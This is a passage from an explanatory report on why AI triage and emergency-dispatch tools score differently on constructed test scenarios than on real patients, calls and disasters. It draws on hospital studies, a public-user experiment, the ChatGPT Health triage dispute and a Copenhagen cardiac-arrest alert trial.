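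Late facts matter even when a model does use them. Qwen3-32B, the larger model that Ge and colleagues used for comparison, was right in 81% of their acted emergencies by the end of the conversation. But it gave its first diagnosis after about 8% of the conversation on average, with a stated confidence of 88%, and only 64% of those first diagnoses were right. A benchmark that uses complete transcripts therefore overstates the model's accuracy for a crew that acts on its first suggestion.

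Tools that advise patients directly have a similar weakness. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), language models chose the right level of care in 66.9% of rounds when they had enough information and 33.5% when they did not. According to the benchmark's error analysis, much of the difference depends on whether a model detects that information is missing. A tool can also look robust to missing facts because it used few of the facts it was given. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026), one general-purpose model's results hardly changed when researchers removed key findings from descriptions of sick children, but it disagreed with the nurses' ratings in more than half of the cases throughout.

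These studies all used typed text, so none of them measures how sirens, crying or a failing phone battery would affect a tool that has to transcribe speech first.

### A label that records the rule instead of the outcome

A perfect score against START does not show that START itself puts the right patients first. Some evidence on that comes from a 2003 train crash in California. *Does START triage work?* (Kahn, Schultz and Miller, 2009) compared the colours that paramedics assigned there with what hospital records later showed about each patient. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* (Bazyar, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2022), a review of 13 studies, reports that of 148 injured people, 44.6% were given the right category, 53% one that was too urgent, and 2% one that was not urgent enough.

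Only about 9% of the people tagged red met the researchers' criteria for red. START caught every patient who met those criteria, but there were very few of them. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* gives a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 100% for that 100% sensitivity. Some of the mistakes may also have come from the paramedics rather than from START itself. A tool that applied START without error might therefore have beaten 44.6% at the crash, but its perfect test score would not have shown how far below 100% it fell there.

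START sometimes understates urgency, so testers cannot allow for its errors by assuming that it always overstates it. *Comparison of START triage categories to emergency department triage* (2015) applied START and the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level hospital scale, to the same patients, 21 of whom needed an emergency intervention. The top three levels of the hospital scale included 95% of the 21, while START's red and yellow categories included only 33%. Because three of five levels is a broad range, the hospital scale may also have included more patients who did not need an intervention. But a tool trained to copy START would have called two-thirds of the 21 minor and still scored full marks on a test that used START as the answer key. Bazyar and colleagues cite another analysis in which the share of patients START sorted correctly ranged from 27% to 99%, so no single correction would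 fit every incident.

Labels from people have a related weakness. The tests on children's cases used urgency levels assigned by nurses, and *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* warns that a model trained on such labels may reproduce existing practice. If nurses at one hospital routinely underrate the urgency of quiet children's cases, a model that does the same scores higher than one that rates those cases correctly.

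### A different mix of cases

Test designers like balanced sets because they contain enough cases of every category to measure. But the share of alerts that are correct falls as an emergency becomes rarer, and figures from a real service show by how much.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that analysed 169,049 emergency calls in Copenhagen during a randomised trial. Of these calls, 1,110 were confirmed cardiac arrests. The model's sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity was 97.4%. The table applies these rates to the trial's actual mix of calls and to an invented test set in which half the calls are arrests.

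| | Balanced test set | Real calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,000 | 169,049 |
| Cardiac arrests | 500 | 1,110 |
| Correct alerts | 425 | about 944 |
| False alerts | 13 | about 4,366 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 97% | 18% |

The model is the same in both columns. An alert multiplies the odds of an arrest by 0.85 / 0.026, or about 33. In the balanced set, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 33 to 1. In Copenhagen, they start at 1 to 151, so an alert raises them to only about 1 to 4.6.

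This is the easiest part of the gap to correct, because an agency usually knows how many arrests it handles and can calculate the correction before buying anything. Dockès and colleagues explain that Bayes' rule is enough to make the correction when a condition becomes rarer or more common but presents in the same way. Medical researchers routinely make such corrections. The *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, which tested 22 rules for sending injured patients to specialist centres in England, had 928 patients with major trauma in a sample of 2,607, or 36%. After weighting the sample to represent everyone with a non-trivial injury whom the ambulance services saw, the researchers estimated the true figure at 3.1%. They could do this because their patients came from a known population. A tester who uses casualties invented by a language model has no such population to weight to, and so has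 to get the real proportions from another source.

The correction applies Bayes' rule to the sensitivity measured in the test, so it will give the wrong answer if the arrests in the test are easier to recognise than real ones. If every scripted caller is standing beside the patient, but some real callers are in another room or have already left the house, the tool's sensitivity will be lower on real calls than in the test.

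### Conditions that change during the incident

Suppose a tanker is leaking chlorine and the wind is from the west. A tool recommends evacuating the eastern side, which is right. Twenty minutes later the wind turns, and the buses sent to collect residents are now parked in the path of the gas. A test that scores one answer to one description would mark the tool correct without checking whether it changes its recommendation when the wind turns.

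Long incidents involve many decisions, and the chance of at least one error grows with each. If a tool were right 95% of the time at each of ten reassessments, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. In practice, a later answer might correct an earlier error or build on it. A test of single answers can't show which of these a tool tends to do.

The buses show a more awkward problem with the formula. The tool's own advice put them where they were, so p(c), the mix of situations in which the tool is used, depends partly on the tool. If a different tool had sent the buses north, the situation at twenty past two would have been different. Records of old incidents can't supply the right weights, because they show what happened after somebody else's decisions. A simulator that responds to the tool's advice can help if it models wind, traffic and human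 behaviour well enough.

Conditions also change between incidents. Dockès and colleagues list population change and the introduction of new diagnostic codes among the causes of dataset shift in medicine. When a dispatch centre rewrites its call-taking questions, it changes the input to every tool that depends on the answers, even if the emergencies are the same.

### Competition for the same ambulance

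Most tests score each casualty separately, as if an ambulance were always available. In an incident, the harm from an error depends on who else is waiting.

Suppose a crash leaves two people who will die without rapid transport and four with broken limbs, and a cautious tool tags all six red. If six ambulances are available, the four errors waste some fuel. If only two are available and each takes one red-tagged patient at random, the first run will carry 0.67 critical patients on average, with only a one in fifteen chance of carrying both. The tool's recommendations, and therefore its test score, would be the same in both cases.

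Researchers who evaluate triage rules know about this trade-off. *The Use of the Shock Index to Classify Patients* treats missed critical patients as the more serious error and uses sensitivity as its main measure, but it also warns that over-triage can overwhelm limited resources in a mass casualty incident. Language models rarely come with any statement of how they balance the two errors. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), which compares 18 model variants on emergency triage, argues that triage is a decision problem as well as a prediction problem. A model that isn't told how to weigh a missed emergency against a needless referral still applies some weighting, but nobody chose it. Even a well-chosen weighting would be right for only one level of available resources. It should change as ambulances run out, and a fixed set of scenarios with a fixed scoring rule can't test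 whether it does.

Averages over long periods hide the same effect in ordinary dispatch. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that following every alert would have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens over 16 months, an increase of 2.7%. A city could probably absorb the extra three or so a day when demand is low, but on a busy night such as New Year's Eve, one of them might take the only ambulance within reach of a real cardiac arrest.

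### Test text that hints at the answer

The person who writes a test scenario knows the answer, and the wording can reveal it. When Ge and colleagues had a language model turn ambulance reports into dialogue, the drafts tended to contain conclusions that a real crew would have to reach themselves. For example, a draft might call a patient "combative", where a real crew would have seen the patient shouting and pushing people away. The researchers added an editing stage to replace such labels with descriptions of behaviour. Without it, a tool could have found the right protocol by matching words in the dialogue with words in the rulebook.

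Tests with chemical names give a rough measure of how much the form of the input can matter. Surana and colleagues asked models to convert between systematic notations, such as a formula and a standard scientific name, and the models were right 91.7% of the time on average. When the conversion involved everyday names or the official numbers used for dangerous goods, accuracy fell to 60.5%. A systematic name contains most of the answer, so a chemist can work out the formula of 2-methylpropan-2-ol from the parts of its name, but not from 1120, the number on a tanker carrying the same substance. The comparison is imperfect because the models received a worked example and an instruction to reason step by step only for the systematic notations. But a caller or driver reporting a spill is much more likely to have the everyday name or the number.

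Testers can check scenarios for hints by deleting the findings that should determine the answer and running the test again. If a tool still picks the right triage colour for casualties when the scenario no longer describes their breathing, pulse or responses, it is getting the colour from something else in the text.

### A generator with the same blind spots as the tool

People whose hearts have stopped sometimes gasp. Suppose the language model that writes the scenarios has learned little about this and always describes cardiac arrest as "not breathing". None of its scenarios will include a gasping patient. If the tool under test uses the same model, or one trained on similar text, it may misjudge these patients, and the test will not detect the error. In the formula, q(c) is then zero where L(c) is large. Gaps of this kind tend to fall on hard cases, whereas an ordinary gap could fall on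 easy or hard ones.

Using another company's model to write the cases may not be enough. The six models that Srirag and colleagues tested came from four developers, yet they agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. A majority vote among them did not solve the problem.

Language models can also miss faults in generated text that a person would notice. Ge and colleagues had an emergency medical professional and two language models judge dialogues produced by several methods. For one older method, the professional found 35% of the lines realistic, while the language models approved 78%. For the researchers' own method, the two figures were almost equal. The professional reviewed only 43 scenarios and the models reviewed thousands, but the smaller sample is unlikely to explain a gap of 43 percentage points. A developer who relied only on the language models would have accepted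 test dialogues that the professional found mostly unrealistic.

Ge and colleagues used Qwen3 models to generate their dialogues and trained Qwen3 models on them, but they sensibly tested the trained model on conversations performed by actors. This exposes faults that the generator and the trained model share, as long as the actors' conversations include cases where those faults would appear.

### A thousand cases may be worth only a few

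Generators also make a test look larger than it is. If a program produces a hundred casualties by changing the age, sex and street name in one description of a crush injury, a tool that misreads the description will probably misread most of the hundred. Survey statisticians use a standard formula for the number of independent cases that such a set is worth:

- Effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

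The effective number of independent cases is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of cases, m is the number that share each template, and ρ is the correlation between the results on two cases from the same template. For a hundred casualties from one template and ρ = 0.2, this is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 100 / 20.8, or about five. Making more casualties from that template hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 / 0.2 = 5. A hundred casualties spread evenly over ten templates are equivalent to about 36 independent ones.

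A large test with no serious errors is therefore less reassuring than it seems. The upper limit of about 0.6% after 500 cases without a serious error holds only if the cases are independent. If the 500 came from 25 templates with 20 cases each, and ρ were again 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 104 independent cases and the limit would be nearly 3%. Testers rarely know ρ in advance, but they can estimate it from how strongly the errors cluster by template. If there are no errors, they cannot estimate it and should assume a cautious value. Buyers should ask how many separate templates, source records or prompts a test set came from, as well as how many cases it has.

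### The case for scenarios

Defenders of scenario tests can reply that real records are also partial, biased and local, and that for disasters they hardly exist. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a systematic review, includes studies that tested triage rules on 195,709 and 530,695 trauma patients, but none of those patients were in a mass casualty setting. Datasets from actual disasters are much smaller. *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity* covers 105 people who came to one hospital within a day of an earthquake, and the researchers worked out the START categories afterwards from the notes. Such a dataset leaves out people who died at the scene or went to another hospital. Collecting records from a second place may not help, because independent datasets can share the same bias, as Dockès and colleagues point out. For example, if severely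 ill patients are hard to recruit in one city, they are probably hard to recruit in another.

Scenarios can also cover events that have not happened yet. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Will Happen Next*, built a system that adapts accidents from one field to another and develops each in several directions. Their benchmark has 4,300 three-step developments in ten fields, including urban rail, where fires are too rare to leave many records but can cause stampedes. A tester can hide facts in a scenario too. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) recommends synthetic patients with deliberately incomplete histories, where the evaluator knows what was left out. Hospital notes can't provide this, because they seldom record what a patient failed to mention.

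A scenario can show what a tool does in a stated situation, such as whether it asks about breathing when the caller hasn't mentioned it, or withdraws its evacuation advice when the wind turns. It can do this if the situation is physically possible and the right response comes from something other than the model that wrote the case, such as a written rule, a physical calculation or a panel of experts. The first condition needs checking. Hu and colleagues show an unchecked language model describing a pedestrian crossing on a motorway, and a car that can travel another 500 kilometres with 5% of its battery left.

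It fails for questions about how often a tool will be right. Inventing a rail fire makes q(c) greater than zero and lets a tester estimate L(c), but it doesn't show p(c), the share of real incidents that are rail fires. That figure has to come from records or an openly stated guess. Testers can therefore get further by using scenarios to measure performance on rare and awkward cases, and records to decide how much weight each kind of case should get. The expected loss stays unknown for kinds of incident that appear in neither source. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* accordingly treats strong simulator results as a requirement for further testing, not as grounds for deployment.

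## How results on constructed cases compare with results on real ones

To measure cleanly how a model's results differ between invented cases and real patients, researchers would run the same model on both and have the same clinicians label both. The hospital studies below test models only on real patients, so a reader has to compare their results with other teams' tests of similar models on invented cases. Two other projects come closer to the ideal design. In one, members of the public had to describe a scenario to a language model themselves. In the other, researchers ran a damage-mapping model twice on the same buildings after a hurricane.

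### Language models on real hospital patients

*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used the records of all 16,107 visits by adults who walked into the emergency department of a German university hospital between October 2023 and February 2024. The models received what the triage nurses had entered, such as the main complaint, vital signs and short notes, and assigned each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), where level 1 is the most urgent. The researchers used the nurse's level as the reference label and measured the models' agreement with it by weighted kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance).

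Agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The highest agreement came from taking a model through the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) one question at a time instead of asking it for an ESI level directly. Benning and colleagues conclude that this procedure seemed to matter more than the model's design or size.

*Prompt for a) individual models and b) ensemble setting*, a prompt file that fits this design but does not name the study, sets out such a procedure for GPT-5.1. The model first decides whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention now (level 1). If not, it decides whether the patient is at high risk, confused or in severe distress (level 2). It then estimates how many kinds of resource the patient will need, such as blood tests or a scan, and judges whether the vital signs are dangerous. Ordinary code turns the answers into a level. One sample patient in the file has a numb left arm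 and has had chest pressure since five o'clock. The note is in misspelled German shorthand and gives no age or breathing rate, and few invented cases look like that.

The file also shows why agreement with nurses does not guarantee safety. The prompt that gives the model all the ESI rules at once includes an instruction to consider moving a level 3 patient with dangerous vital signs up to level 2. In the step-by-step version, a patient who needs several resources stays at level 3 regardless of pulse. If the study used the file as written, its best score came from the step-by-step version, which omits one of the scale's safety checks.

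Benning and colleagues also tested whether the models gave the same answer twice, and found substantial variation in 23% of cases. The models were also overconfident, and their stated confidence differed from their actual rate of agreement by about 10 to 36 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

A larger study found weaker agreement. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, used 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki, where 25 doctors had assigned ESI levels as patients arrived. Seven models received the recorded facts, rewritten as short English cases, with the same instruction. DeepSeek v3.1 agreed most with the doctors, scoring 0.467, and GPT-5 in its fast "Instant" mode agreed least, scoring 0.176. (The abstract gives Claude Sonnet 4 the same score as DeepSeek, but the results section gives 0.402.)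 The researchers excluded unusable answers, such as referrals to clinics that don't exist, which removed between 2.1% and 9.6% of cases, depending on the model. In a working department, those patients would have no recommendation, so the scores slightly overstate how well the models would perform.

Scores on invented cases are much higher than on real ones. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three newer models each gave 150 responses to written questions about breathing problems. Weighted kappa was 0.84 for Grok 4.1 and 0.92 for ChatGPT-5.5. In Thessaloniki, Grok 4.0 scored 0.261 and GPT-5, in its slower "Thinking" mode, scored 0.258.

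This looks like a collapse, but the share of exact matches hardly differs between the two settings. Grok 4.1 chose exactly the right level in 63.3% of its responses to the invented questions. The best agreement in Thessaloniki went with an exact match in 61.7% of real cases. Part of the explanation is in how weighted kappa works:

- Weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error expected by chance)

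A lower kappa on real patients doesn't by itself show that a tool makes more mistakes on them, because kappa also depends on how the patients are spread across the levels. Real patients cluster in the middle levels, while test designers tend to spread their cases out. Suppose a tool is one level off in 30% of cases and right in the rest, so its average squared error is 0.30. If a test has equal numbers of patients at all five levels, and the tool uses each level equally often, chance would produce an average squared error of 4, and kappa is 1 − 0.30 / 4, or 0.925. If instead 10% of patients are at level 2, 60% at level 3 and 30% at level 4, and the tool uses the levels in the same proportions, chance would produce an average squared error of only 0.72. Kappa then falls to 0.58, although the tool's error rate hasn't changed.

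Constructed and real cases also differ in their labels. Authors usually write constructed cases to have a clear answer, but a real patient's label records one clinician's decision, and another clinician might have decided differently. Benning and colleagues say that their best result, 0.747, approaches the agreement between human raters reported in other studies. Even an excellent tool could not score much higher against such labels.

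The mix of patients and the doctors' labels can't account for most of the difference between GPT-5 Instant and DeepSeek, because both models rated patients from the same department and were compared against the levels the same doctors assigned.

Overall agreement is also a poor guide to which patients get the wrong level. On average, all seven models in Thessaloniki rated patients as more urgent than the doctors did. Yet GPT-5 Instant predicted admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients the doctors thought needed it. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy* reports a similar pattern in 37 real emergency patients. ChatGPT 4.0 agreed with the doctors most often (76%) but gave unsafe advice for eight patients. Ada, a symptom-checking app, agreed less often (62%) and gave unsafe advice for five. The sample is too small to rank the two tools on safety.

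### When members of the public describe the case

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how models perform when a person has to describe the case to them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a reader of each scenario should consider. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned them at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Each group gave 600 responses.

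The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the user.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real users with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

With real users, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, because users left out facts and the models sometimes misread what they wrote. Users then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the users' final lists were hardly more accurate.

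In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user added more symptoms later. Test designers often exclude such incomplete messages. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), for example, required every message to contain all the facts needed to assign the right triage level. The median message was 564 words long, which is more than most frightened people would write.

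The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in almost the same words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Simulated users did not reproduce most of this. They chose the right level of care about as often as the models alone, as if having to describe the case to a model did not lower accuracy. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were right either every time or never. When a scenario's score with simulated users was ten percentage points higher, its score with real users was only about two or three points higher, and for naming conditions the two scores were unrelated. This is a serious problem for developers who test tools on simulated callers, because the simulation fails to predict even which cases will go badly.

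Several things limit how far the result applies to emergency services. The participants were not ill but were paid £2.25 to read about symptoms. A real patient might describe her own pain more fully, or panic and describe it worse. The participants also had no trained person asking them questions, and asking questions is most of a call-taker's job. The models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions.

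The size of the gap also depends on the task. It was about 60 percentage points for naming a condition but only about 12 for choosing the level of care, the task that matters more to an ambulance service. People with a model did no better or worse than the control group at choosing the level of care, but the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

### ChatGPT Health and the argument over its test

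OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race and sex or whether a relative played down the symptoms. Three doctors set the reference labels on a four-level scale, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now.

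The tool was most accurate in the middle of the urgency scale. On vignettes with one correct answer, it was right for 93.0% of the patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 76.9% of those who should see one within two days. At the extremes, it was right for 35.2% of those who could stay at home and 48.4% of the emergencies.

The 52% under-triage rate comes from 33 of 64 responses about just two patients, one with worsening asthma and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check of 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the tool did not under-triage any. If Ramaswamy and colleagues had pooled all 192 responses, the rate would have been 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the tool misses real emergencies, because the six conditions were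 not chosen to match what real users ask about. The asthma result is still a serious finding. The tool identified the man's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but decided the case was not an emergency because he could speak in full sentences.

The test also revealed odd behaviour that an average would not show. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but never when the message also included normal laboratory results.

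Critics objected to the form of the questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the tool to answer with one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether these instructions caused the failures. For their first experiment, language models wrote 17 new scenarios under a doctor's direction. Five models did better on patient-style messages without the restrictions (70.1%) than with them (63.6%). On an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 trials when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Both Claude models were right every time in either format.

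The critics then repeated the experiment on the 60 original vignettes with six models, and the advantage of free text disappeared. A doctor had checked that the rewritten messages kept the same facts and urgency.

| Message | Form of answer | Within the accepted range, 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
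| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The 50% is hard to interpret. Every free-text answer in that group advised the patient to get care the same day, but the scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so the language models that scored the answers chose the later one. Also, 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital depend on something the patient should check first, and in a real conversation the patient would reply. The format explains only part of the failure, though, because "today" is still too slow for a man who needs an emergency department now.

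Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region, so their reply doesn't refute the finding about that product. Using the original study's data, they point out that on the basic versions of the 60 vignettes, ChatGPT Health scored 80.0%, close to the other models, and under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes. The 52% figure comes from adding the other variants.

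The objection to making a model answer with a single letter matters less for dispatch software than for a consumer chatbot. A dispatch tool usually has to choose one category from a fixed list, so this test format is close to how an emergency service would use the tool.

### START at a real train crash

Before language models existed, people who sorted casualties by hand also did worse on real cases than on constructed ones. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* includes a randomised trial in Qatar in which 50 doctors and 50 nurses sorted 40 cases on paper or a computer. The review reports accuracy of 90% in the intervention group and 70% in the control group. The paramedics at the Californian train crash were right in only 44.6% of cases.

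Kahn and colleagues had expected each START category to reach at least 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but none reached both. The crash involved a commuter train carrying 262 people and a freight train carrying two, according to *Exploring the accuracy of triage after disaster* (2009). The published percentages imply that only about 28 of the 148 people whose records the researchers analysed needed more than minor care, and only two of those needed it immediately. With so many minor injuries, most of a cautious rule's errors were bound to be over-triage.

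START was much better at ranking patients by severity. When one of two patients turned out to be more badly hurt, that patient had an 81% chance of having the more urgent tag. Red-tagged patients also reached hospital sooner than the others. When ambulances are scarce, ranking patients correctly may matter more than putting each in the right category, and a test that counts only exact matches does not measure ranking.

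Real conditions account for only part of the drop from 90% to 44.6%, because the reference label also changed. It was START's own answer for the training cases and hospital records for the crash.

Under-triage was more common in other groups of real patients. Bazyar and colleagues describe an American study in which START under-triaged 33% of 100 injured patients and over-triaged 12%. Of the 105 earthquake patients in Taiwan, 20 were not sent home, and the results in *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity* imply that START classed nine of those 20 as non-emergencies.

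### A drone-imagery model after two hurricanes

After Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, Florida's emergency responders used a model that labels building damage in drone images. Its developers had trained it on CRASAR-U-DROIDs, a research dataset of labelled drone imagery. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions*, believe this was the first use of such a system by emergency managers during a real response. They did not measure its accuracy there, so its field and benchmark scores cannot be compared. However, they ran the model more than once on the same buildings with different inputs, which isolates the effect of field conditions well.

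At Dekle Beach, a coastal community hit by Helene, the connection was too poor to send the full image. The drone team shrank the image until each pixel covered about 25 centimetres of ground, a much coarser resolution than that of the images the model was trained on. Manzini and colleagues judged the resulting labels invalid and did not pass them on. When they later got the full image and ran the model again, 82.6% of the labels were different.

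The model also needs a map of building outlines, and the outlines at Dekle Beach did not line up with the image. Correcting them by hand changed 39.1% of the labels. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) calls this a performance loss of at least 39.1%, but the figure measures how often the labels differed between the runs with the original and corrected outlines, and neither run was checked against the actual damage. The figure matches 18 of the 46 buildings whose outlines the team corrected, and the earlier percentage matches 38, so both come from a small sample in one place.

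A benchmark would also have made the system look faster than it was in practice. The model assessed 415 buildings across both hurricanes in 18 minutes, but the images took about a day to reach it because the field teams had limited connections and more urgent uses for them. The results came back as map files, and an emergency centre had only one specialist who could open and interpret them, who was soon overloaded. After Debby, the developers added plain lists with street addresses.

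A related model labeled roads as damaged or clear after the same hurricanes. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) reports that responders immediately inspected roads labeled damaged but largely ignored the "clear" labels. They therefore caught false alarms quickly, but a fallen tree on a road labeled clear could go unnoticed until somebody drove there. A benchmark that counts both errors equally would not show that missed damage is more dangerous than a false alarm.

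### What separates large gaps from small ones

Performance dropped most when the model received worse information than it had in the test. Members of the public left out symptoms, and the drone team had to shrink its image. In both cases the model was unchanged, and a higher benchmark score would not have predicted the drop.

Models did better on real patients when a clinician had already collected the facts and the question was narrow. The step-by-step ESI procedure is one example. In another, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, gave a language model 10,000 pairs of real emergency visits and asked which patient in each pair was more urgent. HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) reports that the model's performance was similar to a doctor's manual review. Choosing between two patients is easier than assigning one of five levels,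 since a guess is right half the time, but it is close to the decision a dispatcher faces when two calls are waiting and one ambulance is free.

A constructed test can also understate how well a tool would perform in real use if it imposes a restriction that real use would not. The clearest example is Gemini 3.1 Pro's asthma answers, although no real patient was involved and the same change of format made several models slightly worse on the full set of vignettes.

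It is unclear how much newer models would narrow these gaps, because the hospital studies described here used older ones. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, but on 50 invented cases. Better models should misread fewer records and may ask for missing facts more often, but they can't recover detail that was lost when an image was shrunk.

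For a dispatch centre, the hospital studies are the closer comparison if the tool reads a form completed by a trained call-taker. A tool that listens to the caller directly is more like the models in the Oxford experiment, which had to rely on whatever an untrained person thought to mention.

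## What happened when tools advised dispatchers on live calls

The results so far mostly measure a tool's own answers. In practice, a dispatcher sees the tool's answer during a call and then decides what to do, so dispatch centres need to know whether the tool improves those decisions. The best way to test this is to show the advice on randomly chosen live calls, hide it on the rest, and compare the decisions. Researchers in Denmark and Sweden have each run one such trial.

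### Alerts for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

Copenhagen's emergency medical service handles about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training. Blomberg and colleagues ran their model on these calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Every second, the model recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. When the probability passed a fixed threshold, software randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. For calls in one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, while for calls in the other, the system only recorded the time of the alert.

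The model was as accurate on live calls as it had been on recordings. Its sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity 97.4% on live calls, compared with 84.1% and 97.3% in a replay test of 108,607 recorded calls, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. Both sets of calls came from the same dispatch centre, so the close match shows that a test on old calls can predict accuracy on new calls in the same place, but not how the model would perform in another city or language.

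The 85.0% covers only the calls that the model processed. It missed a quarter of the 226,130 incoming calls because the researchers' servers were too small for the load. Blomberg and colleagues report that the downtime affected arrests and other calls equally. If so, the installed system detected only about 64% of all arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5% of those on the calls that the model processed. A replay test can't reveal this kind of failure, because recordings can be processed whenever the server is ready.

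The main comparison covers 654 confirmed arrests that the model had detected.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

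The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = .15). A small benefit is still possible, since a rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The times barely differed.

The trial had little room to show a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of ten percentage points, the gap between the model and dispatchers in their earlier study. But the trial included only calls that triggered an alert, and dispatchers who weren't shown the alert still recognised 90.5% of the arrests in those calls. Following every alert could therefore have raised recognition by at most 9.5 points.

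The model and the dispatchers mostly recognised the same arrests, which is unsurprising because both depend on what the caller says. Lee and colleagues describe a later analysis of the arrests the model missed. Common causes were misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, and language barriers, all of which can also mislead dispatchers.

### Why the alerts changed so little

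Only about 18% of the model's alerts were correct, as calculated earlier, compared with 55.8% of dispatchers' own suspicions of cardiac arrest.

Even when an alert was correct, the dispatcher usually recognised the arrest without it. In the control group, the system hid 2,661 alerts, and only 32 of them concerned an arrest in the main analysis that the dispatcher missed. A dispatcher who followed up every alert would therefore learn of an otherwise missed arrest about once in 83 alerts. Ignoring alerts is understandable at that rate, but a dispatcher who did so could miss arrests like those 32.

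The timing also suggests that the alerts did not often prompt dispatchers to act, since that should have made recognition much faster when the alert was shown. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared. When the system hid it, they did so 22 seconds after it would have appeared.

If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests over 16 months and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each additional arrest. The trial doesn't show how many of the 54 patients would have survived.

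In 22 calls, the screen showed a correct alert, but the dispatcher still did not recognise the arrest. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, suggest that dispatchers lacked trust in the tool. They point to the many false alerts and to the screen, which showed neither the words that had triggered the alert nor the model's confidence. Under the protocol, dispatchers had to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, and could then disregard the alert. Lack of trust is a plausible explanation, but it came from workshops with outside experts and the tool's developers, two of whom are among the paper's authors, and nobody tested it on the dispatchers.

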